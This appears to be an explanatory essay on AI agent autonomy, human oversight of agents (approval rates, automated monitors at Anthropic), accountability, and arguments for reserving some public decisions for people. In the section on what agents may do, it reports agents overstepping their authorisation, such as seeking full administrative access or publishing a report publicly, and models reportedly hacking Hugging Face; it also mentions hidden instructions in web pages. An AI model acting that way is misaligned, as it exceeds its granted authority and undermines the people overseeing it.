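*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user. Its example is a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

| The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
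|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Comment, request changes or pause the work |
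| Approver | Chooses sources, questions and data, and asks only for passwords or for confirmation of the report's format | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report and works around every obstacle | Read the log or switch the agent off |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so the developer chooses how much autonomy it has. A developer can make a capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

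The approver has less influence than the title suggests. The agent asks whether to format the report as bullet points but chooses the data itself, although the data affects the conclusions far more than the format does. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent is at level 5 for the few actions it submits for approval and at level 7 or higher for the rest.

To measure an agent's autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose letting it attempt a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. The less involvement it needs, the higher its autonomy level. But this test mixes autonomy with capability. A poor agent that never stops to ask would get a low rating because it would need a lot of help to pass, yet it would make mistakes on its own when a company used it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes another method, which scores the code that runs an agent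 for its possible impact and for the oversight it allows. This is cheaper and safer because nobody has to run the agent, but as Feng and colleagues point out, code can't show how the agent and its users interact.

### What users allow

Some of the most detailed evidence on users comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on its models.

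At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

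Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each step and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Interruptions in 9 per cent of turns also don't show that anyone was watching during the rest.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help users, but as with deferral, the machine largely determines which decisions users see.

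Among the customers' agents, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. The share with human involvement was 87 per cent on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, as a bank can't with a letter to a borrower.

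Asking users to approve each action has turned out to be a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session it replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

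An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But real users also seem tired of being asked, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

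In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. An organisation can choose a different default for its staff. This is what Park calls "stacked delegation", in which the vendor sets a system's limits, the organisation configures it within them, and the organisation's managers still answer for the decisions. A vendor can therefore give agents more authority by changing a default, even at companies whose managers never discussed the change.

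### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic also publishes figures on the agents that do its own research. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means the AI completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is one step below full autonomy on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

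The company reported these figures itself, based on its own work records, including staff messages, and how much of a task the AI "led" is a matter of judgement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measurements.

About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions the company analysed from August, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Whoever writes the rules for selecting those 50 may have more real authority over the agents than the people who read the records.

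A billion actions a month are too many to approve by hand, since at ten seconds each the job would take about 17,000 people working full time. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If an agent and its reviewer each need an hour for a piece of work, making the agent ten times faster only cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66.

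### What an agent may do and what it can do

An AI agent's passwords, tools and network connections may let it do more than its instructions permit. For example, a bank may tell its agent to deal only with loans more than 90 days overdue, but the agent's login may open every account because the bank's software doesn't offer more limited access.

An agent can also take on more authority during a task. Anthropic describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. The automated check stopped both, but a company's list of stopped actions can't show how many it missed. Outsiders can also get an agent to overstep by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads.

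In 2026 some agents acted outside their authorised scope. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Such failures weaken the case for giving an agent authority just because it is capable. Capability tests usually count finished tasks, and an agent may finish more of them by bypassing restrictions. Suppose a finished task is worth €50 to the bank and a serious breach of scope costs €100,000. One agent finishes 80 per cent of its tasks and commits a serious breach in one in 10,000. A more capable agent finishes 95 per cent but commits a serious breach in one in 1,000. On average, the first earns the bank €30 a task, while the second loses the bank €52.50. By the earlier rule of thumb for rare errors,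 the bank would need about 30,000 tasks without a serious breach to show that an agent's breach rate was below one in 10,000.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas almost all turns in Claude Code are much shorter. The company warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent runs. Even a fair comparison would show only that the agent could finish longer tasks, not that it would stay within its instructions, so people may be sensibly cautious in withholding some of that autonomy.

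### Whose act was it?

Suppose the bank's agent passes the wrong borrower to a debt collector. An employee gave the instruction, the bank connected the agent to its accounts, and a developer trained the model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that such contributions can be impossible to separate in practice, because the agent's behaviour varies by chance, changes as the user interacts with it, and adapts to circumstances. In their example of a research agent, the user sets the purpose of a report, but the agent decides which sources to trust and how to weigh conflicting information.

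They propose to stop trying to separate the contributions when reasonable record-keeping can't do it. For injuries, the law would then either make the enterprise pay without proof of fault or compensate people through a no-fault scheme. The borrower would not have to argue about the model's inner workings, but someone would still have to decide whether the bank or the developer was the responsible enterprise.

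Mukherjee and Chang also discuss authorship, where the problem seems harder than it does for harm. Nobody may be able to tell whose idea a paragraph was, but the bank's records should show who gave the agent access to the accounts and with what limits. A court could start from that grant of access instead of trying to explain each action. As with other automated decisions, the borrower should be able to claim from the bank. The bank would then have a good claim against the developer if the agent had bypassed a restriction that the bank had set properly.

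Finding out who granted an agent its authority becomes harder when agents use other agents. Feng and colleagues' definition allows an agent's user to be another agent. The bank's agent might ask a tracing company's agent for a borrower's new address, and the bank's employees might not know that the second agent exists.

### Authority with limits

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company profits from faster agents, but its experiment with testers supports the argument. Other controls on agents also have to work even when reviewers are tired, and avoid long waits.

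Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary government guidance published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and to define checkpoints where a person must approve. The limits don't cause delays or need a reviewer's attention, since an agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment. Checkpoints do both, and an organisation that sets too many will end up with reviewers who approve everything. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles from operator to observer to set controls, which are stricter for more autonomous agents.

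An organisation can keep checkpoints rare by reserving them for irreversible or expensive actions. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 200 actions needs approval for one or two of them, and it may be able to do other work while it waits. The bank could also let its agent write off up to €100 per borrower without asking, but it would need to limit the total as well, because 500 write-offs of €99 cost €49,500. It is difficult to know which actions belong in each group. A deletion is reversible only if there is a backup, and even if the bank corrects a false report of default within a week, the borrower may already have lost a job offer because of it.

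The bank could instead let an agent earn authority gradually. In Azevedo's model, the agent's record of uncorrected work on each kind of task sets the most authority it may have there. Older results count for less because the work and the agent can change. Feng and colleagues would add an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party would test the agent before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the model, its tools or its environment. Most of the delay would come before deployment. A certificate at the approver level would guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but people could still approve its requests without reading them.

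Building a record also takes a lot of review at first. Azevedo calculates the share of an agent's work that people must review to reach a target quality *p*:

(*p* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*)·*c*),

where *s* is the share the agent gets right unaided and *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct. If the agent is right 55 per cent of the time, the target is 80 per cent and reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, they have to review 85 per cent of the work. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, reviewing everything would raise the quality to just 61 per cent. A good record on small write-offs is also weak evidence about how the agent would handle large ones.

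Governments have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than their supervisors. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, under which Congress can give power to expert agencies and courts can review how they use it. He writes about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the thresholds at which a company must test its models for risks, but a bank could apply the same principles to its AI agent.

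Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle", and be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. By that standard, a bank's instruction to an AI agent to "collect the overdue loans" would be too vague. The bank should specify which borrowers the agent may contact and what it may offer them, and keep some decisions, such as taking a borrower to court, for people. Agencies must also consider all the evidence and give their true reasons rather than reasons invented afterwards. Courts can check whether an agency has done this even when they can't judge the technical decision itself. People affected by a proposed rule can comment before the agency adopts it, much as a borrower could tell the bank about an illness before the agent refers her to a debt collector.

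A bank can cancel its AI agent's login, just as legislators can take back an agency's power, but this works only if someone notices the problem in time. Anthropic's internal agents averaged about 45 decisions an hour each in August, so an agent working at that pace could make 360 in an eight-hour night.

Reviewers have less to do under this approach than when an agent constantly asks for permission, because they set the mandate once and then check a sample of decisions. Claude Code's users refused only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. People may therefore think harder about a few large choices, although many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. The agent can also keep working while someone reviews its earlier decisions. But a later review can't undo an irreversible action, such as sending a letter, so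 those actions still need a check beforehand.

The duty to give true reasons is harder to apply to an agent because language models often leave out what influenced their answers. Caputo suggests that studying models' internal workings and monitoring their reasoning could eventually give people more assurance about agents than they have about human officials. For now, the bank's reviewers should compare the agent's reasons with the log of what it read and did.

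## Should some decisions stay with people even if machines decide better?

Most of the reasons so far for involving a person in a decision have concerned mistakes. Suppose now that a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. A benefits office receives 10,000 disability claims a year. Its officials get 8 per cent wrong, its machine gets 4 per cent wrong, and the machine treats no group of claimants worse than the officials do. If officials decided every claim, they would make 400 more mistakes a year than the machine would, and some of those would leave disabled people without an income.

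Many people would still want an official to decide, and many governments agree in principle. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important decisions made by AI. Anyone who defends this right when the machine is more accurate has to show that something else matters enough to justify the extra mistakes.

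### Being heard by someone who understands

A claimant may want to explain that she can walk to the shops on a good day but can't reach the bathroom on a bad one. According to the argument from dignity, an office with power over her owes her a chance to give her side. That chance matters only if the listener can understand her and change the decision because of what she says. A machine can process her words but can't understand them, so it can't give her what the office owes her, however accurate it is.

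The first premise has a long history in legal philosophy. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites Lon Fuller, who thought courts differ from other institutions because the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. It also cites Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

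The best-known reply is Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and harmful effects on society. It concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Huq also considers machines suited only to decisions that are made in large numbers and for which there is enough past data, which includes welfare, hiring and bail but excludes many trials. He argues that people are always involved, because they build and run the machines, so the dispute is about when they get involved.

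Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. It would cover fair procedure, privacy and discrimination as well as accuracy. He takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious employee looked into it. A right to a human decision would guarantee everyone in her position a decision by an employee, but not that the employee would be conscientious. Huq's right would let her demand a better background check, which would also help people who never complain.

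Letting people appeal a machine's decision to a person can add mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which the parents who object to a machine's grades are mostly wealthy ones whose children deserved low marks. Suppose the machine gets 50 of 1,000 grades wrong, and 100 parents appeal, ten of them with good reason. If teachers correct eight of those ten grades but also wrongly raise 20 of the other 90, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62.

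These are good reasons to reject a general right, but they don't fully answer the disabled claimant. Her account of good and bad days may not be in any file, and a low average error rate doesn't show that anyone considered it. A language model could change its answer in response to her account, which weakens the premise that a machine can't respond to what she says. Defenders of the dignity argument want a listener who also knows what it is to be in pain or to depend on someone else's decision. But an official who confirms 300 refusals a day isn't such a listener either. The argument therefore supports a hearing before someone with the power to change the result, but not a rule that an official merely sign off on it. It is strongest for decisions that judge a person's conduct, such as criminal convictions, and weakest where an office only has to check a figure.

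### Discretion and mercy

German law requires a person to take part in some kinds of administrative decision. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law says that it "may" do something, such as order the demolition of a house built without permission. It has a margin of assessment when it must apply a standard, such as a civil servant's suitability for promotion, and the courts leave part of that judgment to the authority. A fee fixed by a published table involves neither, so a machine may charge it if a legal provision permits this.

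This rule exists because legislators grant discretion when they can't foresee every case and want someone to look at the one that arises. A programmer who fixes the answer beforehand turns the choice back into a rule. German courts already find a legal error when an official has discretion but fails to use it. Another section of the Act requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss.

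Section 35a protects less than it seems to. It applies only to fully automated decisions, so it doesn't stop an official from confirming every demolition order a machine proposes. Parliament can also pass another statute letting a machine exercise discretion in a particular field. People are often least consistent where they have the most discretion, as the differences between asylum judges showed, so a machine's consistency might be most valuable in the cases that section 35a reserves for officials.

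Mercy presents the same difficulty. Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, argue that human oversight should act as a machine's conscience, because no programmer can write down every rule and people use judgement about whether and how far to follow one. They point out that laws leave room for judges to be merciful and that a machine has no ethical sense of its own. Yet they also write that people show mercy "in consideration of social hierarchies". If judges forgive respectable defendants more readily than poor ones, a poor defendant may do better with a machine that makes no exceptions. Mercy is a reason to keep a human decision only if people show it for the right reasons, which somebody would have to check.

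### When nobody is sure what is right

Defenders of human decisions often argue that machines can't explain their decisions, while defenders of machines reply that people are entitled only to the better decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, thinks both arguments overlook normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known. For example, a self-driving car may calculate almost exactly whom it would injure by swerving or staying on course, and its designers may still not know which it should do.

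Suppose the benefits office has overpaid a woman €3,000 by mistake, and the law lets an official waive repayment. The official thinks it 60 per cent likely that fairness to other claimants requires repayment, and 40 per cent likely that the woman's hardship should come first. Wrongly waiving the debt would be a small injustice, which we can count as 1. Wrongly demanding repayment would be ten times as bad. The expected injustice is 0.6 if the official waives the debt (0.6 × 1) and 4 if the official demands repayment (0.4 × 10). The official should therefore waive the debt, despite thinking repayment is probably right.

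She will probably write in her letter that hardship outweighs equal treatment, which isn't quite what she believes. Cox argues that even honest judges who respond rationally to such uncertainty won't generally give explanations that match how they reached their decisions. If Cox is right, wanting an explanation that matches how the decision was reached is no reason to prefer a person.

But normative uncertainty also weakens the case for letting the machine decide, because its builders may not know which decision is better. They usually pick an objective and build it in. A machine that follows the most probable view would demand the €3,000, which illustrates Cox's complaint that simply picking an objective ignores the stakes. She adds that picking this way violates dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse on one view and no better on any other.

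Engineers could program the official's probabilities and weights into the machine so that it waives the debt too. This would work for cases like the one they had in mind, but somebody would still have to choose the 60 per cent and the factor of ten in advance for thousands of people, whereas the official can revise both after meeting the woman. The machine also might not follow such instructions, since GPT-4o kept dismissing sympathetic facts when Posner and Saran told it to weigh them. Machines are more useful for the factual part of the problem, as Cox allows. A machine could estimate how likely the woman is to lose her home if she has to repay, and leave the official to judge how much that matters.

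### People whom voters can remove

According to the argument from legitimacy, public power in a democracy must trace back to people whom the public can remove. Nobody can vote a machine out of office or make it resign, so a machine shouldn't exercise public power even if it would do so more accurately.

The obvious reply is that voters don't elect benefits officials either. They elect a parliament, which makes the law and supervises the minister responsible for those officials. A machine can take an official's place in that chain, and may carry out parliament's instructions more faithfully than a tired official would.

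This reply works where parliament has given instructions, but where it hasn't, whoever decides the case also makes some of the law. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compared judges in unsettled cases to subordinate legislators. Chesterman argues that for some public questions, the answer matters less than how and why someone reached it, and whom the public can hold to account. He describes Chinese courts where software shows judges similar past cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed ruling differs too much from them. The judge keeps formal authority, and rulings probably become more consistent. But a judge who hesitates to depart from past data will find it harder to develop the law, and a machine that decided alone might never develop it.

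In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand. He held that relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, even if algorithms make better decisions. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which is that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Danaher considered whether society could resist such systems or adapt to them, for example by having people review them, and doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things we value.

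One reply is that voters don't understand how tax offices or central banks work either, but rely on auditors, courts and journalists, who can examine machines too. Danaher's worry is therefore most serious for systems that even those specialists can't follow. It also matters more for setting the rules on disability benefit than for deciding a single claim.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued more broadly that states and economies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI systems take over this work step by step, a government will depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Votes may then count for less, even if elections continue. This can happen without any machine disobeying anyone, and every step can look like an improvement. The researchers also expected losses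 of influence in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another, until people could no longer reverse them.

This is a reason to keep people in government however accurate machines become. But it is a prediction about whole societies, and voters who still control the law could slow the process or tax the machines and share out the proceeds. It is also little help in choosing which decisions to reserve for people. Having a person decide one more disability claim does almost nothing to preserve citizens' power, but it doubles that claimant's risk of a mistake. The argument is stronger for jobs in which people can refuse to carry out an abuse of power, such as soldier, police officer, prosecutor or judge. But refusal isn't always enough. Tribunal members cancelled individual Robodebt debts for years, and the scheme continued.

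### What people consider fair

A more practical argument for keeping human judges is that people may obey courts less if they consider machine judges unfair, even if the judgments improve. There is evidence that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people see machine judges as less fair. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who wanted a refund for a damaged camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost every time. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the decision process. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average than the human judge. The gap was about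 as large for the camera as for the prison sentence, with no statistically significant difference between the three cases.

A second experiment tested only the bail case, with 5,086 participants, and found a gap of 0.58 between the fairness ratings of human judges and algorithms. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30, together about equal to the gap, so an algorithm that offered both seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But hearings and understandable decisions raised human judges' ratings at least as much, so the gap remained when both kinds of judge offered the same procedure. Courts could use this result to defend replacing a hurried judge who gives no hearing, but not one who already listens and explains.

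Chen and colleagues also estimated why the algorithm scored lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test. If they are roughly right, the public's objection to machine judges has less to do with dignity than philosophers suppose, and might fade as machines are shown to be accurate and thorough. But participants were judging a stranger's case, and might care more about being understood in their own.

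Explanations specific to the case narrowed the gap between automated and human decisions in a German experiment. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official letters about a refugee's request for a transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons or only general ones, automated decisions scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. When the letters explained the individual case, the difference fell to about 0.2, because these explanations raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones. It made little difference overall whether the letter gave the cause of the refusal or described what would have changed the result.

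An uninformative explanation, stating only that the office had followed the applicable regulations, also raised people's ratings of both kinds of decision by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Later experiments found something similar about human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions by a person, an algorithm, or a person who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Having a person make the final decision with the algorithm's advice removed the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the person barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that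 participants rated joint decisions much like human ones.

The 2026 study warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. The Amsterdam judges refused to count Uber's symbolic reviews as human decisions, but most participants in these experiments would apparently have accepted similar reviews. Public acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether a person should decide. A government that relied on it could employ people to glance at files without correcting the machine's mistakes, and lose no public support.

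### Who pays for a human decision, and who may give it up

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. It went back to human judgement, which Huq reports had a far lower hit rate. The residents got the decision they preferred, but some of their neighbours probably waited longer for safe pipes.

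People harmed by human error are easy to overlook because they usually can't tell that a machine would have decided differently. At the benefits office, a rule that officials must decide every claim causes 400 extra mistakes a year. If the office instead lets claimants ask for an official and 5 per cent do so, officials decide 500 claims and make about 20 extra mistakes. The number may be even lower if those who ask tend to have unusual circumstances that an official understands better than the machine. But a claimant could just as reasonably ask for the machine if she expects an official to be prejudiced against her.

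Whether people should be allowed to give up a human decision depends on whom it protects. A hearing protects the claimant, so she should be free to give it up if she understands the choice. But the choice isn't free if a machine decides today and an official takes three months, because a claimant without savings can't wait. People also can't give up protection on behalf of others. A defendant may prefer to have an algorithm decide on his bail, but his possible victims also have an interest in that decision. The people an autonomous weapon might hit never get to choose.

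The deployer has the weakest claim to make this choice, because it saves money by replacing the official with a machine. But it should be free to offer more human involvement than the law requires, as long as it tells people if this makes mistakes more likely.

Only a legislature can properly give up human decisions that protect the public as a whole. Section 35a reflects this by requiring a legal provision before an authority fully automates a decision. Such a law should name the decisions it covers, so that members of parliament know what they are handing over and voters know whom to blame. A majority shouldn't use the law to take hearings away from a minority that depends on benefits, which is a reason to protect some hearings in a constitution. Parliament also has to be able to change its mind. If it repealed the law five years after the benefits office dismissed its last trained officials,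 there would be nobody to decide the claims.
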